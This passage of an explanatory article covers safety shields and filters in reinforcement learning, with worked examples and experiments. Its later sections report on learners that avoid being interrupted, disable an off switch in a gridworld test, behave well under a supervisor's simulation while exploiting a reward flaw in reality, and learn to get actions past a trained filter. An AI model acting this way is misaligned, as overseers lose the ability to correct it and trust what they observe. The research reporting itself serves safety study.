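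Their predictive shield checks whether the robot's plan is safe for the next few steps. If not, it simulates various moves with the shield active and picks the one it estimates will lead to the goal soonest. It checks the chosen move once more before the robot executes it, so a wrong prediction can waste time but can't cause a collision.

| Shield | Steps taken, relative to the shortest route | Computing time per step |
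|---|---|---|
| Always stop | never arrives | not applicable |
| Predictive, horizon 0 | never arrives | not applicable |
| Predictive, horizon 1 | 1.062 | 1.15 s |
| Predictive, horizon 2 | 1.046 | 1.76 s |

Stopping is sometimes the best choice. In another test, a gate on the route was closed until the third step. The simple shield waited and then took the shortest route, while the predictive shield with horizon 1 needed about 6% more steps on average. If the gate had stayed closed until the seventh step or later, going around would have been faster, but the simple shield would still have waited.

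Moving obstacles are much harder to predict. An obstacle that moves one cell at a time could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of the grid. If the shield must keep the robot out of all 25, the robot has few places to go.

### The smallest safe change

A robot's speed or steering angle can take any value in a range, so the shield can't list every possible action. Engineers instead use a safety filter, which executes the safe action closest to the proposed one. *FAITH* (2026) writes this as choosing the action *a* that minimises ‖*a* − *a*₀‖², subject to *B*(*s*, *a*) ≤ 0, where *a*₀ is the proposed action, *s* is the current state, and *B* is a function that is positive for unsafe actions.

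Many filters take their safety condition from a control barrier function, a function *h* of the machine's state that is at least zero wherever the machine is safe. The condition limits how fast *h* can fall, and the limit tightens as *h* approaches zero. *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) gives the general definition, which requires that some available action always meets this condition.

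Suppose a robot moves along a line towards a wall at position 10. If *x* is its position, the distance left is *h* = 10 − *x*. The filter limits the robot's speed to 0.5 × *h*. At position 8, the distance left is 2 and the limit is 1. If the controller proposes a speed of 3, the filter executes the closest permitted speed, which is 1.

| Position | Speed limit | Executed speed if the controller proposes 3 |
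|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The robot keeps getting closer to the wall without hitting it. From position 8, the distance left is about 1.2 after one second, 0.7 after two and 0.3 after four. The factor of 0.5 sets how cautious the filter is. With a factor of 2, the limit at position 8 would be 4, and the filter would leave the proposed speed of 3 unchanged.

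Minimal interference here means that the filter leaves the proposed action alone wherever that action already meets the condition. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (2026) shows the same property for a more general class of machines.

Like the tank's shield, the filter is reliable only if its model is accurate. The calculation assumes that the filter adjusts the speed continuously. If it adjusted the speed only every three seconds, the robot would travel from 8 to 11 at a speed of 1 and hit the wall. The calculation also assumes that the robot can slow down from 3 to 1 instantly. A heavy vehicle can't, so its barrier function must account for the braking distance. *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* says the method's main drawback is that a suitable function is hard to find.

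The smallest change at each moment may also be a poor choice over a whole journey. Suppose a robot is heading for a goal directly behind a pillar. The smallest safe change is to slow down, so the robot stops in front of the pillar instead of driving around it. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) warns that a filter can make a stable controller less stable, and proposes tuning the controller and the filter together.

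Filters that work from camera images face both problems at once. Nobody can write down a barrier function for "the contents of this bag must not spill", so researchers train a model that summarises each image in 512 or more numbers and learn the safety condition from those numbers. In an experiment in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot arm without a filter spilled the bag's contents. A filter that switched to a separate safety controller whenever it predicted danger prevented the spill but also stopped the arm from lifting the bag. The paper therefore develops filters that change the arm's movement as little as possible. However, *FAITH* notes that finding the smallest change can take a lot of computation when the safety condition is learned and the machine has many joints.

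## Grid-world learners trained while a shield corrects them

The tank's controller learns by trial and error, so a shield that changes the controller's actions also changes the experience it learns from. If the controller proposes to open the valve and the shield keeps it closed, the controller observes the result of a closed valve. It's less clear what the controller should learn about opening the valve.

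Researchers often study this question in grid worlds, small simulated boards on which a robot moves one square at a time. After each move, the robot receives a reward, a number that might be positive for reaching a goal and negative for a crash. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. The robot looks for the policy with the highest total reward, where later rewards usually count a little less.

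Q-learning is a standard way to find such a policy. The robot keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each move, it updates the estimate:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves with each update, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the robot moves north for no immediate reward into a square where the best estimate is 10. Its estimate for north rises from 0 to 4.5, then to 6.75 after the same move again, and gradually approaches 9.

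### Credit for a replaced action

Now suppose there is a wall to the east. The robot proposes east, and the shield moves it north instead. The robot can update its estimate for north as usual. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to update the estimate for east:

- **Punishment:** the robot gives east a negative reward, although no crash took place.
- **Shared reward:** the robot gives east the same reward that north earned.

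The table shows the final estimates if a move south is worth 4.5, the punishment is 3 points, and the robot counts future rewards as usual in both cases.

| Proposed move | Executed move | Estimate with shared reward | Estimate with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | north | 9 | 9 |
| South | south | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| East | north | 9 | 6 |

With shared reward, choosing east, toward the wall, earns the robot as much as choosing north, so the best policy can include either. If an engineer then removes the shield, the robot may crash.

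With punishment, north ends up with the higher estimate. In the long run the safe replacement always does, because the robot can propose it directly and avoid the punishment. But training stops after a limited number of moves, and an unsafe action that the robot has never proposed in a particular square keeps its starting estimate, which may be higher than the estimates for the safe moves. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore conclude that the shield must stay on after training in both cases.

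The robot can also submit a ranked list of moves instead of a single one. The shield executes the first safe move on the list, or another safe move if the list has none. With a list of three, the robot can update up to four estimates after one step: three for the unsafe moves it listed and one for the move the shield executed.

### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested these variants on two grids. In both, the robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or a moving opponent. The smaller, 9-by-9 grid also had four bombs, and the robot was not allowed to stay on one for more than two steps in a row.

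On the 15 by 9 grid, only the robot that proposed a list of three moves and received no punishment found the best path. Robots that proposed one move at a time, or that received punishments, settled on worse paths. Punishment shouldn't change the best policy in the long run, so these robots may have needed more training.

On the 9 by 9 grid, a shielded robot with a list of three reached the maximum score even with punishments, and it learned faster than the robots without a shield. An unshielded robot with ordinary penalties for breaking the rules also reached the maximum, but it fell short when the researchers made those penalties large. Large penalties are a common substitute for a shield, and here they made the robot worse at its task without preventing violations during training.

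The other experiments used different kinds of learner and task:

- **Driving:** a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block, using a neural network to estimate the value of each heading. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training. With a shield and no punishment, it learned faster and never crashed.
- ***Seaquest*:** in this Atari game, a submarine collects divers. The shield made it surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers. The learner obeyed both rules and scored about as well as it did without the shield.
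- **The water tank:** learners with and without the shield all found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

A shield can speed up learning because a robot that doesn't crash has more time to find the goal. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, measured this in a maze full of traps. A robot that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps. With a shield, it survived and reached the exit after about 47 steps on average. The benefit was smaller in a task where the robot had to escape a faster pursuer. The shield raised a randomly moving robot's chance of reaching the exit from about 1% to 8%, because a shield keeps the robot out of danger but doesn't guide it to the goal.

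Recent grid-world tests support the case for keeping a shield. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot crosses a slippery floor next to lava. With shields that allowed a 1% or 0.1% risk, the robot earned high rewards early in training and had few violations. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

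### When a shielded learner still finds the best policy

Q-learning's estimates provably converge to the correct values if the robot keeps trying every action and reduces its learning rate suitably. The proof assumes that each action in each situation has fixed probabilities of leading to each outcome. A shield seems to violate this assumption, because the executed action may differ from the one the robot proposed.

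Alshiekh and colleagues answer this by treating the shield as part of the environment. In the combined environment, proposing east can result in a move north. A situation consists of the robot's position and the shield's internal state. This is an ordinary learning problem, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges here. It finds the best policy for a robot with a shield, but that policy may perform terribly if the shield is removed.

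The argument has two conditions. The first is that the shield's way of choosing replacements must not change over time. The shield may choose at random, but for each situation and robot's list, the probabilities must stay the same. Suppose the shield alternated, replacing east with north for a thousand steps and then with south for a thousand. The estimate for east would keep moving between 9 and 4.5 without settling.

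The other condition is that the learner can see the shield's state. Suppose the tank is half full, the valve is closed, and the controller proposes to open it. The shield keeps the valve closed if it closed one second ago, but lets it open if it closed three seconds ago. A controller that sees only the water level can't distinguish these cases, so the same proposal seems to have different effects for no reason. Showing it the shield's state solves the problem but gives it more to learn, since the tank's game has about six states for every water level. If the rules concern only the present position, such as "don't enter a wall", the robot's own view of the board may be enough.

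Shields that learn during training violate the first condition. Waga and colleagues regularly rebuild theirs, and the list of catastrophic mistakes kept by Shperberg and colleagues grows with each new accident. If such a shield eventually stops changing, the convergence argument applies from then on. But if the shield has wrongly classified a safe action by then, it may permanently block the best policy. Shperberg and colleagues note that this could happen if an engineer saves memory by storing the list in a compressed form that keeps every mistake but sometimes treats a safe action as catastrophic.

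*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that strict safety rules during training don't have to limit how good the final policy can be, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. The policy is trained in an environment where every action passes through a safety filter. Because the filter handles safety, the policy only has to learn the task, and the two together can achieve the best performance possible under the safety constraint.

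The shield still has to allow the actions that the best safe policy would take. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows what can happen when a shield is too strict, using a two-player version of *Snake* in which each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before the other does. A shield that blocked any move with more than a 1% risk of collision kept its snake away from some apples, which gave the opponent time to win. In training, a shield that allowed risks up to 50% did slightly better.

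### Masking, replacing and projecting

A shield can deal with unsafe actions in three ways. Masking removes them from the learner's choices in advance, as a preemptive shield does. Replacement lets the learner choose, then substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one, though the substitute may be very different from what the learner chose. Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the learner's choice, as a safety filter does.

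Suppose a robot can turn its wheels by any angle from −40 to 40 degrees, but only angles from −10 to 10 are currently safe. The learner proposes 30 degrees.

| Design | Executed angle |
|---|---|
| Replacement with a random safe action | any angle from −10 to 10 |
| Replacement with a fixed fallback | 0, for example |
| Projection | 10 |
| Masking, by shrinking the whole range | 7.5 |

Masking is simple on a grid. If the robot would choose its three moves with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the shield masks the first, the others rise to 60% and 40%. Masking angles is harder because there are infinitely many of them. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in the last row of the table, which compresses the full range into the safe one. It changes safe proposals too, so a proposal of 10 degrees becomes 2.5. The learner can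 adapt to this, but the method works only if the safe actions form a box with the same centre as the full range.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three designs on two simulated tasks, keeping a pendulum upright and holding a small drone steady. They used five versions of common learning algorithms and trained each ten times. All the shields used the same set of safe states. None of the shielded learners broke a safety rule, but on the drone task the unshielded learners were still breaking the rules at the end of training.

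Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward on the drone task and required fewer corrections than projection did. Masking did well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the drone.

One likely reason is that each design gives the learner different experience. Random replacement spreads its trials evenly over the safe actions, while projection concentrates them at the edge of the safe range. Actions at the edge often leave fewer safe actions for the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave the drone with almost no choice. Random replacement also makes unsafe proposals less attractive. In the earlier example with shared reward, if the shield chose at random between north and south, proposing east would be worth 6.75, less than the 9 the robot gets by proposing north.

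Replacement has to find only one safe action, while masking has to check every action the learner might choose. Projection has to solve an optimisation problem at each step, and it needs a fallback because small numerical errors can leave that problem without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the engineers already have a suitable safety condition, such as a control barrier function.

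### What the learner should record

The same benchmark compared four ways to record a corrected action:

| Action the learner records | Reward it records |
|---|---|
| The proposed action | the reward that the executed action earned |
| The proposed action | that reward minus a penalty |
| The executed action | the reward that it earned |
| Both actions | a penalised reward for the proposal and the full reward for the executed action |

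On the drone task, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections for both replacement and projection. These learners did better than the average learner without a shield. Recording the executed action improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement.

Krasowski and colleagues explain that some algorithms assume the learner chose every action in its records. PPO, a widely used algorithm, is one of them. The further the executed action is from anything the learner would have chosen, the more misleading the record becomes. In 30 test runs on the pendulum, a projection shield corrected 28% of a PPO learner's actions when it had recorded only executed actions, 3% when it had recorded its proposals, and none with a penalty. TD3, which can learn from actions it didn't choose, needed no corrections in these tests whichever record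 it used.

Penalties therefore helped here, although punishments were associated with worse paths on the 15 by 9 grid. The learners' designs may explain the difference. The grid robot kept a separate estimate for each move in each situation, so a punishment for one move taught it nothing about the others. The benchmark's learners used neural networks, which can generalise from one penalised action to similar ones. Penalties also give a learner a reason to avoid correction, which can cause problems.

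### Why projection can leave a learner without directions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes another weakness of projection, which it calls action aliasing. In the steering example, proposals of 12, 25 and 40 degrees all become 10 degrees and earn the same reward, so a learner that proposes 40 gets no sign that 12 would be closer to safety.

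The effect depends on where the engineers put the projection. They can treat it as part of the environment, so that the learner has to discover from experience that all these proposals lead to the same result. Or they can make it the final step of the policy and calculate the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposal. For any proposal above 10 degrees, that derivative is zero, so the example provides no information about how to adjust the proposal. When an action consists of several numbers, the derivative is zero only for changes at right angles to the edge of the safe set, and the learner can still learn about changes along the edge.

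Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, both arrangements have the same best achievable value. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the projection was part of the policy. With suitable remedies, however, that arrangement could match or beat the other.

A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 points per degree and the shield reduces proposals of 12 and 40 degrees to 10. The learner loses 0.2 points for the first and 3 for the second, so it can tell which way to move. A fixed penalty would be the same for both. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners with proportional penalties often did better than those with fixed penalties or none, and a 2025 study that confirmed this on real drones.

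Some recent systems train the filter as well. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the filter is a reinforcement learner that decides, in each situation, where to draw the boundary between actions it allows and actions it corrects. It is rewarded for restricting the controller as little as possible. *FAITH* replaces the computationally intensive search for the closest safe action with a neural network that corrects proposed actions. The network starts by passing proposals through almost unchanged, and training gradually puts more weight on safety.

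The guarantee in *FAITH* holds only up to learning errors. While a filter is still learning, the same proposed action can lead to different executed actions over time, so the convergence argument for fixed shields doesn't apply.

### Removing the shield after training

The *Snake* experiments measured how much learners come to depend on a shield. The learner was a reckless snake that earned points for winning by cutting off its opponent. The researchers trained it in four ways, then tested each version with and without a shield. In two of the four training methods, the snake lost 100 points for every move the shield blocked.

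| Training | Wins in 1,000 games without a shield | Wins in 1,000 games with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

When tested without a shield, the snake trained with a strict shield and no penalties did worst. It had never experienced the collisions that the shield prevented, so it hadn't learned to avoid them. Adding penalties to the strict-shield training closed about 45% of the gap between that snake and the one trained without a shield.

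When tested with a shield, all four versions did about equally well, including the one trained without it. In this game, the main benefit of shielded training was that the snake collided less while learning, which matters far more for a real robot than for a simulated one.

Carr and colleagues tested whether a learner that starts training with a shield can later do without it. They used six grid tasks in which the robot sees only part of its surroundings. Each robot trained for 5,000 episodes, and an episode could contain at most one violation. In some runs, the researchers switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes. In others, they phased it out from that point, applying it with a probability that fell gradually from one to zero.

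| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

Phasing out the shield works so well because the robot makes its first mistakes one at a time, while the shield still prevents most others. Each mistake brings a negative reward, and the robot can adjust before the next. If the shield is switched off suddenly, the robot has to learn about every danger at once.

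Even so, 27 violations are too many if each one could kill somebody. Carr and colleagues suggest phasing out a shield when it is overly cautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous. Phasing out the shield can also make the learner easier to verify, because engineers no longer have to analyse the two together.

A learner that seems safe without its shield may become unsafe when conditions change. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) tested a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. In its original task, the controller was safe in every run without a shield and earned more reward than the shielded version. When it had to balance the pole for longer, its chance of staying safe without the shield fell almost to zero, while the shielded version's chance stayed at 100%.

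Adding a shield after training made every snake better, but Jin and colleagues point out that the shield in effect puts the learner in a new environment, where its old policy may no longer be the best. Retraining could take many episodes, and their predictive shield is designed to avoid that wait by simulating moves in advance.

Engineers can also replace the training shield with a stricter one afterward. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) builds a shield from what the learner has observed. During training, this shield allows unfamiliar actions, as the shield by Waga and colleagues does. The final shield treats any action the learner hasn't tried in a given situation as a violation. This should make little difference to a well-trained learner in situations it often visits, but in unfamiliar ones the final shield may block many of its proposed actions.

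## Learners that avoid having their actions changed

A shield affects how much reward a learner earns in each place, so it can also affect where the learner goes. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a street crossing with one parcel. If it proposes "go" and the shield lets it cross, the parcel arrives on time and the robot earns a reward of 10. Half of the time, a car the robot can't detect is coming, so the shield replaces "go" with "wait", the parcel arrives late, and the robot earns 0. The robot can also take a detour over a footbridge, which subtracts 1 from its reward and leads to a place where the shield never replaces "go".

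What the robot learns depends on which action it credits with the result:

- If it credits the executed action, "go" is worth 10, because every "go" that takes effect earns 10. The zeros count against "wait". The detour is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the robot keeps proposing "go", accepts the edits and earns 5 per parcel on average.
- If it credits its own choice, "go" is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The detour is still worth 9, so the robot takes the footbridge.

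Here the detour is better for everyone. But suppose there is no car, and instead a person with an off switch stops the robot at the crossing half the time. The rewards are the same, so a robot that credits its own choices learns to avoid the person.

### A model in which the executed action can differ

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) worked out which learning algorithms behave in which way. They start from a Markov decision process and add a function P(*a* | π, *s*), the probability that action *a* takes effect in situation *s* when the learner's policy is π. Without an enforcer, this is the probability that the policy picks *a*. With the enforcer at the crossing, if the robot always proposes "go", then "go" and "wait" each take effect with probability 0.5.

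The function depends on the whole policy, not just on the proposed action, so the model also covers a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulation before letting the robot act. It also covers accidental changes, such as a damaged motor that no longer carries out some commands.

A learner can respond to such changes by steering towards situations where they reduce its reward less, as the robot does by taking the footbridge. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to do this an adversarial state incentive. The learner can also adjust its policy to avoid triggering a change, a tendency they call an adversarial policy incentive.

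### What each algorithm learns

Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that get the most reward. They don't evaluate individual actions, so every edit that lowers reward counts against the policy that led to it. These methods have both incentives.

Q-learning has neither, if it records executed actions. Its update uses the reward just earned and the best estimate in the next situation, and does not depend on how often the enforcer changes actions. Langlois and Everitt prove that the estimates converge to the values they would have without an enforcer, so the robot learns the policy that would be best if nobody changed its actions.

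Sarsa is a close relative of Q-learning. It replaces the best estimate in the next situation with the estimate for the next action *a*′:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Sarsa's update uses the learner's next action, *a*′, which an enforcer may edit. Virtual Sarsa draws *a*′ from the learner's own policy and ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the enforcer actually executes next, so it accounts for later edits but ignores an edit to the current action.

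To see the difference, suppose the robot must choose its route at the depot, one step before the crossing. Taking the footbridge incurs a penalty of 1, and taking the street incurs none. Without discounting, the algorithms choose as follows.

| Algorithm | Choice at the crossing | Choice at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa | go (10 against 9) | street (10 against 9) |
| Empirical Sarsa | go (10 against 9) | footbridge (9 against 5) |
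| Evolution strategies | footbridge (9 against 5) | footbridge (9 against 5) |
| Q-learning that records proposals | footbridge (9 against 5) | footbridge (9 against 5) |

The last row matters for shields because learners credit the proposed action both under the shared reward described earlier and when the shield is treated as part of the environment. Learners trained in these ways take account of edits. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training a shielded learner's value estimates on the executed action, "not only the proposed unsafe action". In the drone benchmark described earlier, however, learners did best when they recorded their proposals with a penalty. A developer may have to choose between a learner that performs better behind the shield and one that is indifferent to it.

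Empirical Sarsa may also never settle on a policy. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, action A gives a reward of 2 and ends the run, B gives −2 and ends the run, and C gives 1 and lets the learner choose again. The enforcer replaces C with B, but only if the policy is certain to choose C. As long as the policy might choose another action, C is worth more than 2 and looks best. Once the policy is certain to choose C, the enforcer will replace the next C with B. With future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, the value of C then falls to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and A looks better.

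Q-learning's indifference depends on every action taking effect repeatedly in every situation during training, a condition that strict shields break. If the shield never lets the robot cross the street, the robot's estimate for "go" keeps its starting value. A robot that started with an estimate of 20 will propose "go" forever, while one that started with 0 will take the footbridge.

### Interrupting a robot without teaching it to stay indoors

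The result about Q-learning generalises earlier work on off switches. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half of the times the robot goes out, and the operator then has to shut it down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it has more reason to stay inside and sort boxes, although the owner cares more about the boxes outside. Deleting the interrupted runs from the robot's experience is likely to introduce another bias.

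An interruption scheme in their theory has three parts:

- a function *I*(*s*) that gives the probability of starting an interruption in situation *s*
- an interruption policy, such as "stop moving", which the robot follows when interrupted
- a number θ between 0 and 1 that scales down the probability, so that an interruption takes effect with probability θ × *I*(*s*)

A learner is safely interruptible if, for any interruption function and interruption policy, θ can rise to 1 over time while the learner's own policy still becomes optimal. Optimal here means that the policy would earn the most reward if no interruption ever happened again, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains. The definition doesn't require the learner to earn as much as possible while people keep interrupting it.

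The number θ is needed because constant interruptions would stop the robot from exploring. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's schemes, the robot explores on its *n*th visit to a place with a probability proportional to 1/√*n*, and θ is 1 − 1/√*n*. The chance that it explores without interruption is then at least proportional to 1/*n*. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so the robot tries every action infinitely often. However, the button then fails one time in ten on the hundredth visit to a place, and one time in a hundred on the ten-thousandth.

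Q-learning is safely interruptible under these conditions because it always looks ahead to the best next action, even if an interruption prevents the robot from taking it. Sarsa looks ahead to the action the robot takes, so its estimates include the reward lost to interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong use an example with two places to prove that this can change its behaviour. A robot that stays in the first earns 0.9 per step. If it moves to the second, it earns 1 per step, but an interruption there earns 0 and sends it back. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward. Staying is then worth 1.8, and moving is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 if an interruption takes effect at least half of the time. Sarsa therefore learns to stay where nobody interrupts it.

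A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When someone interrupts the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the agent itself. They leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be safely interruptible.

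An operator doesn't always want indifference. If the operator shuts the robot down at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should finish its current job or put the boxes somewhere safe beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### An off switch and a bottle of whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the off-switch problem into a test. A robot crosses a small grid to reach a goal, but an interruption may stop it permanently. It can prevent this by stepping on a button that disables the interruption. In a companion test, a bottle of whisky is in the robot's path. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes most of the robot's later moves random, so the goal is harder to reach.

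Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms on slightly modified versions of both tests:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

No algorithm got "no" in both columns, which is what a designer would want. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions leaves the off switch alone, but it also ignores the effects of the whisky for the same reason.

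The designer can get the desired result by having Q-learning record the executed action after an interruption but the proposed action after the whisky. The learner should then ignore the off switch and avoid the bottle. This works only if the change to the action depends only on the situation and what the policy does there, so it doesn't work for a supervisor who examines how the policy would behave elsewhere.

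The results also showed that whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on which action its update uses as the next action. Researchers had suspected that Q-learning ignores them because it is off-policy, which means that it can learn about one policy while following another. But Virtual Sarsa, which is on-policy, ignores them too.

### A supervisor who tests the policy first

Langlois and Everitt designed their main experiment around a supervisor of this kind. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other place. The reward has a flaw that the agent can exploit in both:

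| Place | Complete the task properly | Exploit the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. For each algorithm, all 100 training runs produced the same policy. The averages in the last column follow from the rewards and the 10% of choices that go astray.

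| Algorithm | Chosen place | Policy in simulation | Policy in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and always completed the task properly would average 1.8. Q-learning does much worse because the supervisor keeps aborting its task and the algorithm never takes this into account. Empirical Sarsa avoids reality, where the supervisor would abort its task. The evolution strategy finds a policy that behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality.

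The evolution strategy doesn't need to represent the supervisor to do this. It compares policies by total reward, and policies of this kind have the highest totals, but it needs far more training data than the other algorithms to find one. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

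Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's probabilities directly, are harder to classify. In another experiment, three actions gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the enforcer tended to execute whichever action the policy was least likely to choose. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy mostly chose the worst action, so the enforcer usually executed the best one, and it earned 0.55. REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, split its choices between the best and the middle action and earned −0.54. It neither ignored the enforcer, as Q-learning did, nor adapted to it successfully. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise description of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work. This gap is significant because developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

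### Where a learner can and can't get around a shield

If a shield is sound and its model is correct, no policy can break the written rule, however long the learner trains. The robot that takes the footbridge doesn't break the rule, because it has found a permitted way to earn more reward. For agents that call tools, *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) seeks a certificate that holds regardless of which controller proposes the actions.

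A learner can still gain from omissions in the rule, errors in the model and anything the enforcer can't observe. Suppose a robot lawnmower earns a point for every square metre it cuts, and its shield keeps it off the flower bed.

The rule doesn't cover noise. If the mower has to stop whenever someone walks across the lawn, it gets the most reward at five in the morning, when the garden is empty. It may learn to avoid the flowers but start at that hour and wake the neighbours.

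The shield's map may also be out of date. If the owner has widened the flower bed by half a metre, the map still marks the new strip as lawn. The mower earns points for cutting the strip, and the shield does not stop it.

Suppose the owner adds a rule that grass clippings mustn't land on the patio. The shield tracks the mower's position but has no sensor for clippings. If cutting fast along the edge earns more points per minute, the mower may learn to do that, and the shield won't detect the clippings that land on the patio.

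The shield doesn't change any actions in these three cases, so the actions take effect and earn points. Q-learning would therefore learn all three habits, just as an evolution strategy would. Choosing an algorithm that ignores edits may stop a robot from avoiding its off switch, but it doesn't close gaps in the rule, the map or the sensors.

Engineers can reduce the pressure by changing the reward, for example by giving no points before eight o'clock. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* notes that the reward and the rule may otherwise conflict.

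The pressure is greater if the enforcer relies on a fallible checker. Suppose a checker misses 2% of the forbidden emails in logs collected without an enforcer. If training then rewards an agent for every email that gets through, the agent may come to propose more of the kinds the checker misses, and the share it misses will rise. Ray shows that evidence gathered without a gate may not show how the system will behave with one. In an early example cited by Langlois and Everitt, an agent learned to get actions past a filter that was itself a trained model.

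### Robots that adapt to their filters

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 leave little doubt that learners adapt to enforcers, though often by relying on them. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of three simulated robots to cross an area with four obstacles. A safety filter prevented collisions during training, and the researchers then removed it to see what the robots had learned.

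| Training method | Episodes with a collision | Robots that reached their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner (SAC) | 98.3% | 100% |
| SAC with penalties for corrections and for approaching obstacles | 44.0% | 11.4% |
| Learning only from executed actions | 8.0% | 99.9% |
| Learning from executed actions and imitating the filter | 0% | 93.4% |

The standard learner overvalued unsafe proposals because the filter had always corrected them before they did any damage. The penalties reduced collisions but also kept most robots from reaching their goals. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that the penalised learner loses reward whenever it approaches an obstacle or another robot, which it must do on every route through a crowded area. Even with the filter switched on, these robots reached almost no goals, because the penalties had led them to avoid the task itself.

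Learning only from executed actions worked much better, which fits the theory that such learners behave more as if the filter weren't there. The remaining collisions fit the theory's condition about exploration, because the filter had kept near-collisions out of the training data and the robots had never learned what to do in one. With 16 robots in the area, learning only from executed actions led to a collision in every episode. The method in the last row adds the missing data by querying the filter on artificial near-collisions, which puts no robot in danger. With 16 robots, it reduced the share of episodes with a collision to 7%.

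If the filter stays on, adapting to it can be useful. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* cites earlier studies in which a controller designed without considering its filter kept attempting unsafe actions, and the repeated corrections made the machine jerk back and forth. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) train and operate with the same filter and learn to avoid unnecessary corrections. *FAITH* gets a similar effect without any safety term in the task reward, because the filter corrects the policy's actions during training.

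### Language models that learn to leave a tool alone

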